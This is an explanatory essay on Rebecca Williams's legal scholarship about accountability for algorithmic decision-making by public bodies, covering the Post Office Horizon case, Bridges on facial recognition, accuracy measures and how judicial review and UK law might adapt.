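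They arrange the usual terms as steps towards accountability. Transparency means that basic information is available, including the fact that an organisation is using an automated system. Interpretability means that people can understand this information. An explanation is an account that the operator gives to a particular audience. The operator mostly chooses what to provide, which the paper calls "push". Reviewability lets the people checking the system "pull" out what they need, including things the operator would have left out. The final step is accountability. Its core is answerability, which means that one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, and may face a penalty if the explanation is inadequate.

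Williams and colleagues give accountability priority for a practical reason, which is that a company can ignore a duty to be transparent if nobody can call it to account. They accept that openness has value in itself, because it treats people with respect, but they think its main practical benefit is that it supports accountability. They draw on administrative law for this point. In a 1994 case about university funding, Sedley J listed the benefits of giving reasons for a decision, including that reasons can alert people to a legal flaw they could challenge.

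How much an organisation should disclose depends on six questions: why anyone wants accountability, how they will get it, who must answer, to whom, for what, and by what standard. The reason for wanting accountability comes first because it settles much of the rest. Suppose a company's system injures somebody. If the aim is to improve the company's own procedures, the engineers answer to their managers, who need enough detail to find the fault. If the aim is compensation, those legally responsible answer to the victim in court, and the judge must be able to understand the evidence. In a criminal trial the jury must understand it too, and publishing the source code might not help the managers, the judge or the jury.

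This makes a vague demand for transparency much more precise. But although the paper's stated aim is "concrete and enforceable" requirements, it mostly provides a method for working them out. It also does not rank the purposes of accountability, which can conflict. For example, an engineer who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to tell managers less.

Williams and colleagues also discuss how accountability goes wrong when people blame "the computer" or whichever human is closest to the machine. The researcher M. Elish calls the second case a "moral crumple zone".

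### Accountable algorithms in criminal justice

Something like this happened to Britain's sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices under contract. Williams uses their case in *Accountable Algorithms and Criminal Justice*, a talk she gave while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal.

The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 2000 and an online version in 2010. Both were unreliable, and branch accounts showed shortfalls that nobody could explain. The Post Office denied that the system was at fault and successfully prosecuted sub-postmasters on the basis that they had stolen the money. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued, and in December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay £58 million. The claimants received £12 million of this after legal fees.

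Williams treats this as a failure of procedural accountability, the ability to find out how a system worked and where it went wrong. The legal problem she identifies is that English criminal courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The technical problem is that a defendant with no access to the software's records could hardly supply such evidence. Williams presents a solution proposed by Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose known bugs, audits, error reports and changes to the system. If these gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that the problems did not affect the evidence.

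A party can disclose only the records it has kept, and Williams offers RAInS as the answer to this technical problem. RAInS would probably have helped the sub-postmasters less than this suggests. The team designed its vocabulary for machine learning, whereas Horizon was conventional accounting software. The prototype also did not cover the stage when a system is in use, which is when error reports and system changes accumulate. Since the Post Office was denying the faults, a duty to disclose would have mattered at least as much as better records.

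Substantive accountability concerns what counts as working well. A system can be free of bugs and still do badly on a measure that matters. Sensitivity is the share of real cases a system detects, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. A system for detecting threats needs high sensitivity, but as Williams points out, one that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. She quotes Berk and colleagues, who argue that this decision belongs to legal and political processes, not to computer scientists.

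Lawyers have long disagreed about the same trade-off. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Lord Hoffmann said in a modern case that the numbers matter, and that a system that freed a thousand guilty people to spare one innocent person might not protect the public.

Williams turns to judicial review to choose between measures, an approach she had already applied to government algorithms in a 2021 article. Under the proportionality test, courts ask whether a decision suits its aim, is necessary, and strikes a fair balance. A court would assess suitability by asking whether the chosen measure shows that the system is achieving its purpose, and fair balance by weighing missed cases against false alarms.

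The question of necessity is whether officials must act on a prediction before they know if it is right. Williams mentions a scheme, described by Rodolfa and colleagues, in which a system flags people for help from social services but the help starts only if they return to court. This avoids intervening in the lives of people who would not have returned, but the help comes too late to keep the others from returning.

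Williams calls her proposal only the beginnings of a theory. Its weakest part is the fair balance test, because it does not specify how many false alarms a judge should accept to avoid one missed case, so Blackstone and Lord Hoffmann could both claim to have met it.

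## The 2021 article on algorithmic decisions by public bodies

The *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* published Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* online in October 2021 and in print in 2022. The article begins with the dispute over A levels, the exams that decide most university places, in England in 2020. The pandemic prevented pupils from sitting the exams, so the exams regulator used an algorithm to produce their grades. After a public row, the government dropped the results and accepted teachers' assessments instead.

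Williams does not want public bodies to give up ADM. Human officials have hunches and prejudices too, and she cites research on judges whose decisions varied with the results of their favourite football team. She asks how judicial review would have to change so that government can benefit from ADM without exposing people to its worst risks.

Even a decision tree on paper is an algorithm, and public authorities have long used those. In a rules-based system, people write every if-then rule that the software follows, so they know exactly what it does, though it may be complicated. In machine learning, nobody writes these rules. In an artificial neural network, for instance, the data pass through hidden layers of connected nodes, and it is much harder to tell why a particular input led to a particular result, although people can still measure how well the system performs.

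### Suns and lightning bolts

Williams imagines a system that has learned to pick out pictures of suns and reject lightning bolts. It looks at 23 shapes, of which 14 are suns and 9 are bolts. It finds 4 suns and misses 10. It correctly rejects 6 bolts and mistakes 3 for suns. There are at least five ways to score this:

| Measure | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of the suns did the system find? | 4/14 (29%) |
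| Specificity | What share of the bolts did it reject? | 6/9 (67%) |
| Precision | What share of the shapes it called suns were suns? | 4/7 (57%) |
| Negative predictive value | What share of the shapes it rejected were bolts? | 6/16 (38%) |
| Accuracy | What share of all the shapes did it classify correctly? | 10/23 (43%) |

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If the suns were cancers, a missed one would matter much more than a false alarm, and sensitivity would be the better guide. A useless system can also score well on accuracy. Software that called every shape a sun would score 14/23, better than the system in the example, without being able to tell a sun from a bolt. A court deciding whether an official could reasonably rely on a system therefore has to decide which measure matters.

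### Facial recognition in *Bridges*

The Court of Appeal faced a real example of this problem in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Mr Bridges argued that this was unlawful, and the court agreed. The police had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on the list, which breached the right to private life. They had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality when they act.

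A police officer had given evidence about deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. The cameras produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct. For men, 64 of 188 alerts were correct (34%), and for women 18 of 102 (18%). The officer said that many of the false alerts for women involved two people with very generic faces, whom the supplier called "lambs". About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts were for people he classed as white north European. He said he had seen no sign of bias.

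All these figures concern precision. The police could not work out sensitivity because they had deleted the data on everyone who did not match, including anyone on the watchlist whom the software missed. The gap between men and women is also hard to interpret, because if fewer women on the watchlist were in the crowd, a larger share of the alerts for women would be false even if the software recognised both sexes equally well. The figures therefore neither prove bias nor rule it out. The Court of Appeal accepted that deleting the data protected people's privacy, but said the software might still have a bias that nobody could assess without it.

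The police also did not know what data the supplier had used to train the software. The supplier said it had used roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not give details for commercial reasons. An expert witness, Dr Jain, replied that without a thorough evaluation of the training data the police could not tell whether it was biased. The court held that the police had breached the equality duty because they had never checked for unacceptable bias, either themselves or through independent verification. It understood the supplier's wish for secrecy, but held that the police could not delegate their duty.

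The police also required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree before anybody acted on a match. This safeguard had impressed the lower court, but the Court of Appeal thought it made no difference. The equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, so a correct outcome in one case does not satisfy it. People also make mistakes, especially in identifying faces, and the police could not find out whether the software was biased by having people check each match.

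The judges said it was not their role to choose between the technical witnesses, but Williams thinks they then did something very similar. She does not blame them, since a ruling that merely told the police to do more would have been little help. She expects judges in later cases to need the same grasp of technical detail.

She also proposes a way for authorities to comply with the equality duty. An authority could demand the training data when it buys a system, but suppliers may refuse. It could accept the supplier's description, but would then have to trust it. Williams would prefer a regulator to inspect the data in confidence, much as the patent office handles commercial secrets. A system that passed would receive a "kitemark", a British badge of tested quality, and an authority that used it would satisfy the duty.

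The court's reference to independent verification supports this idea, but the kitemark probably should not be enough by itself. Software trained on a balanced set of faces may still perform badly with a particular camera, crowd or watchlist, and inspecting the training data would not cover any of these. An authority that relied on the kitemark alone would be placing the kind of trust in technology that Williams warns against elsewhere in the article.

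### Changing the grounds of review

The equality duty comes from a statute, but most of the article concerns the grounds of review that judges developed. These are legal rules whose breach lets a court strike down a public decision.

The rule against bias is less useful than it sounds, because in administrative law it mainly covers decision-makers with a stake in the outcome, whereas critics who call algorithms biased usually mean that they discriminate. Williams expects more from the rules on fair procedure, because courts have sometimes reviewed an authority's choice of procedure as well as how it was carried out. However, courts have tended to prefer the procedures that most resemble their own, and by that standard they would have to reject all software. They will need a better way to decide which system suits which decision.

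Fairness may also require an authority to explain its decisions. In *Bourgass* (2015), Lord Reed held that a prisoner's right to respond is largely worthless unless the prisoner knows the substance of the case. Williams infers that authorities could not use a "black box" where, for example, somebody's liberty is at stake. She supports this with a case from Houston, where a school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. A federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district then settled and stopped using the scores.

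Data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars disagree about whether this means an explanation of the particular decision or only a general account of the system. Williams suggests that judges could use their existing case law on giving reasons to interpret the phrase. Publishing the source code, as French law requires of government, helps explain a rules-based system but is much less useful for machine learning.

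Questions of jurisdiction arise when a statute gives an authority a power only if some condition holds. If officials want a rules-based system to decide whether the condition holds, they must first state their criteria. A human official might have applied the same criteria without stating them, so automation can give a court more to review. Williams accepts that courts would then defer to officials less, and calls this "a necessary price to pay". But less deference gives an authority that dislikes scrutiny a reason to keep its criteria vague.

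With machine learning, the court also has to judge how well the system performs. Under *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), a court can set the range of reasonable meanings of a statutory condition and let the authority decide within that range. Williams asks whether reasonableness in a system means sensitivity, precision or accuracy. She does not match these measures to types of decision in the article, and she only began to do so in her later talk on criminal justice.

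Williams worries more about a machine's errors than a person's, for two reasons. People are at least supposed to overcome their prejudices, while a machine learning system reproduces whatever inequality is in its data. The system may also decide far more cases, so even a lower error rate can harm more people. But bias is easier to measure in software than in people, which in her view increases the duty to look for it.

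Decision-makers must also take account of relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. Williams tests this rule with HP Sauce, a bottled brown sauce that was the favourite brand of "Brexiters" in an analysis of polling data on the 2016 referendum. Even if a public body could lawfully consider how somebody had voted, which is implausible, it is unclear whether its software could use purchases of HP Sauce instead. A human official who inferred votes from these purchases would seem to be acting unlawfully, since a sauce does not cause anyone to vote for Brexit. But the software only looks for correlations, and might predict votes better than the official.

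Williams leaves the question open and says that the law on relevance must become "considerably more sophisticated". Courts cannot yet say clearly when an authority may consider something as ordinary as cost. Officials normally decide how much weight a relevant factor deserves, but she suggests that courts might defer to them less when a system has a particularly bad effect on some group, even one that equality law does not protect. She also wants public bodies, not their suppliers, to make the real policy choices about what goes into a system. They may need to get involved in its design before they buy it, and courts might again defer to them slightly less.

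The rules against delegation and fettering should stop officials from adopting whatever a system recommends. People tend to believe a computer over other evidence and to check it less carefully than they should. Williams cites *Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin judge had seen a private company's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. The state's Supreme Court held that such a score could not be the deciding factor and that judges must give independent reasons for a sentence. The case is weaker support than it appears, because the defendant lost on the ground that the judge had given other reasons. A footnote in the article wrongly states that he won on other grounds. If officials can comply by listing a few more factors, the rule may do little to prevent over-reliance.

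The comparison with medicine is more persuasive. Data may show that a cancer drug works only in patients with a certain mutation, but doctors then test each patient for that mutation before prescribing the drug. A public body that predicts how someone will behave often has no such test. A system that seems to tailor its decisions to individuals may therefore do so less than an official who applies a general rule but is free to make exceptions.

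The last grounds, reasonableness and proportionality, concern the substance of a decision, which Williams had also discussed in *Structuring Substantive Review* (2017). A court could ask whether full automation was necessary when a system that only advised an official would have been enough. It could also use the reasonableness test against feedback loops, in which a system helps to cause what it predicts. Williams's example is software whose prediction of reoffending leads to a prison sentence, which makes reoffending more likely. Courts have struck down measures that did more harm than good or had only a "highly speculative" link to their aim, and she thinks they may need to be similarly strict here.

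### Earlier and later writers

Others had applied these rules to software before Williams. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argued that judges could reinterpret "old" law for the new setting. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, combined administrative law, data protection law and a technical account of automated systems to work out what a reviewing court should ask. Williams cites both. Her main additions are the argument about measures and the view that some of the old rules are too vague to apply to software until courts improve them.

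In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, draws on both Oswald and Cobbe. Following Oswald, he says that courts should check whether an official considered the system's "performance and accuracy" in live use. Williams's example shows that this check is incomplete, because how well a system performs depends on which measure is used. Oswald's approach deals better with the HP Sauce example, because it tests whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and a taste for HP Sauce presumably has no such link.

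Sales also discusses how judges would get the technical evidence they need, a practical problem that Williams mostly leaves aside. Judicial review is meant to be quick and relies on written evidence, usually without experts or orders to disclose documents. A challenge to an algorithm may require the code, expert witnesses and cross-examination, with special arrangements to protect commercial secrets. It is unclear whether a claimant would have to prove that the whole system was flawed. Many people affected by a welfare decision could not afford such a case, even if the courts refined the grounds of review.

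Williams calls the rules against delegation and fettering "useful tools", but Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, is less hopeful about the rule against delegation. He argues that it became permissive when judges adapted it to the needs of large government departments after the war, and that it will be hard to apply to ADM. Sales raises the more basic difficulty that the principle allowing officials to decide matters in a minister's name may not cover a machine.

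### Changes since 2021

Some of the article's account of data protection law is now out of date. When Williams wrote it, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation, generally protected people from significant decisions made solely by automated means unless there was a specific legal basis. A public authority could rarely rely on consent, because people are seldom free to refuse the state. Williams concluded that an authority wishing to rely wholly on automated decision-making needed legislation that authorised it and contained safeguards.

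The UK has since repealed the general ban, as Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules. According to Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a new Article 22C has applied since 5 February 2026. It gives people subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

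These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a guide to the law on human oversight, explains that human review is therefore a way of complying with data protection law and also helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. The safeguards leave out a common type of system, which Engstrom and Williams call a "recommender", where the software produces a risk score and an official decides.

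Huq would fill the gap with the duty to inquire from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about grammar schools. The education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its plan to select pupils, but had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers' help. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on AI should likewise find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The court in *Bridges* required something similar under the equality duty, but Huq's duty would cover every kind of error.

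Writers disagree about how strict this duty should be. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that the existing test is demanding enough for AI. Under that test, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Huq replies that the test can stay as it is, because information about the system becomes essential once an official depends on it. Judges would find this easier to accept than a new standard. But an authority with a plausible assurance from its supplier might pass the test, even though such an assurance was not enough in *Bridges*. Williams's call for less deference is closer to Craig's position.

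Williams thought it only a matter of time before somebody challenged the measures that authorities use to assess their systems. The courts seem to have had few opportunities to rule on such questions. Public Law Project had 55 algorithmic tools on its register as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*, which criticises a lack of judicial scrutiny. One reason may be that authorities withdraw a system before the case is heard, which gives the claimants what they want but leaves the law unclear. Authorities did this with the A-level algorithm and a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications.

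There is also no single regulator yet that could easily take on the kitemark. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body co-ordinated the regulation of AI. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The police in *Bridges* were in a similar position, since they had to answer for software whose training data they had never seen.

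Williams has also argued for legislation. In 2021 The Legal Education Foundation, a charity, commissioned her, Lilian Edwards and Reuben Binns to write a briefing paper on automated and assisted decisions by public bodies. The paper was for a workshop that June on what the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, should put in its next programme. The Foundation's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks Governing the use of Automated Decision Making* (2021) summarises the findings. Data protection, equality law, judicial review and contract law all apply to these systems, but together they are piecemeal, do not secure transparency, and make it harder to find and correct problems at the design stage, before anyone is harmed.

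This is more pessimistic than the article, in which Williams thinks administrative law can do much to regulate these systems if it becomes more precise. The two views are compatible, since a court usually considers a system only after it has affected someone. The Legal Education Foundation drew on the briefing paper in its own response to the Law Commission and asked for public registers, enforceable rights to an explanation and independent external scrutiny. It did not mention a kitemark, but a verifying body like the one Williams proposed could provide that scrutiny.

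The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The Commission had already suggested the subject when the Foundation responded with a briefing paper supporting it. The Commission describes creating a coherent legal framework as "the most significant current challenge in public law" and says that judicial review is poorly suited to scrutinising these decisions. It plans to begin by identifying the main systems in use and the legal obstacles they face. It may then recommend a general framework or reforms for particular departments, or only publish a guide to good practice.
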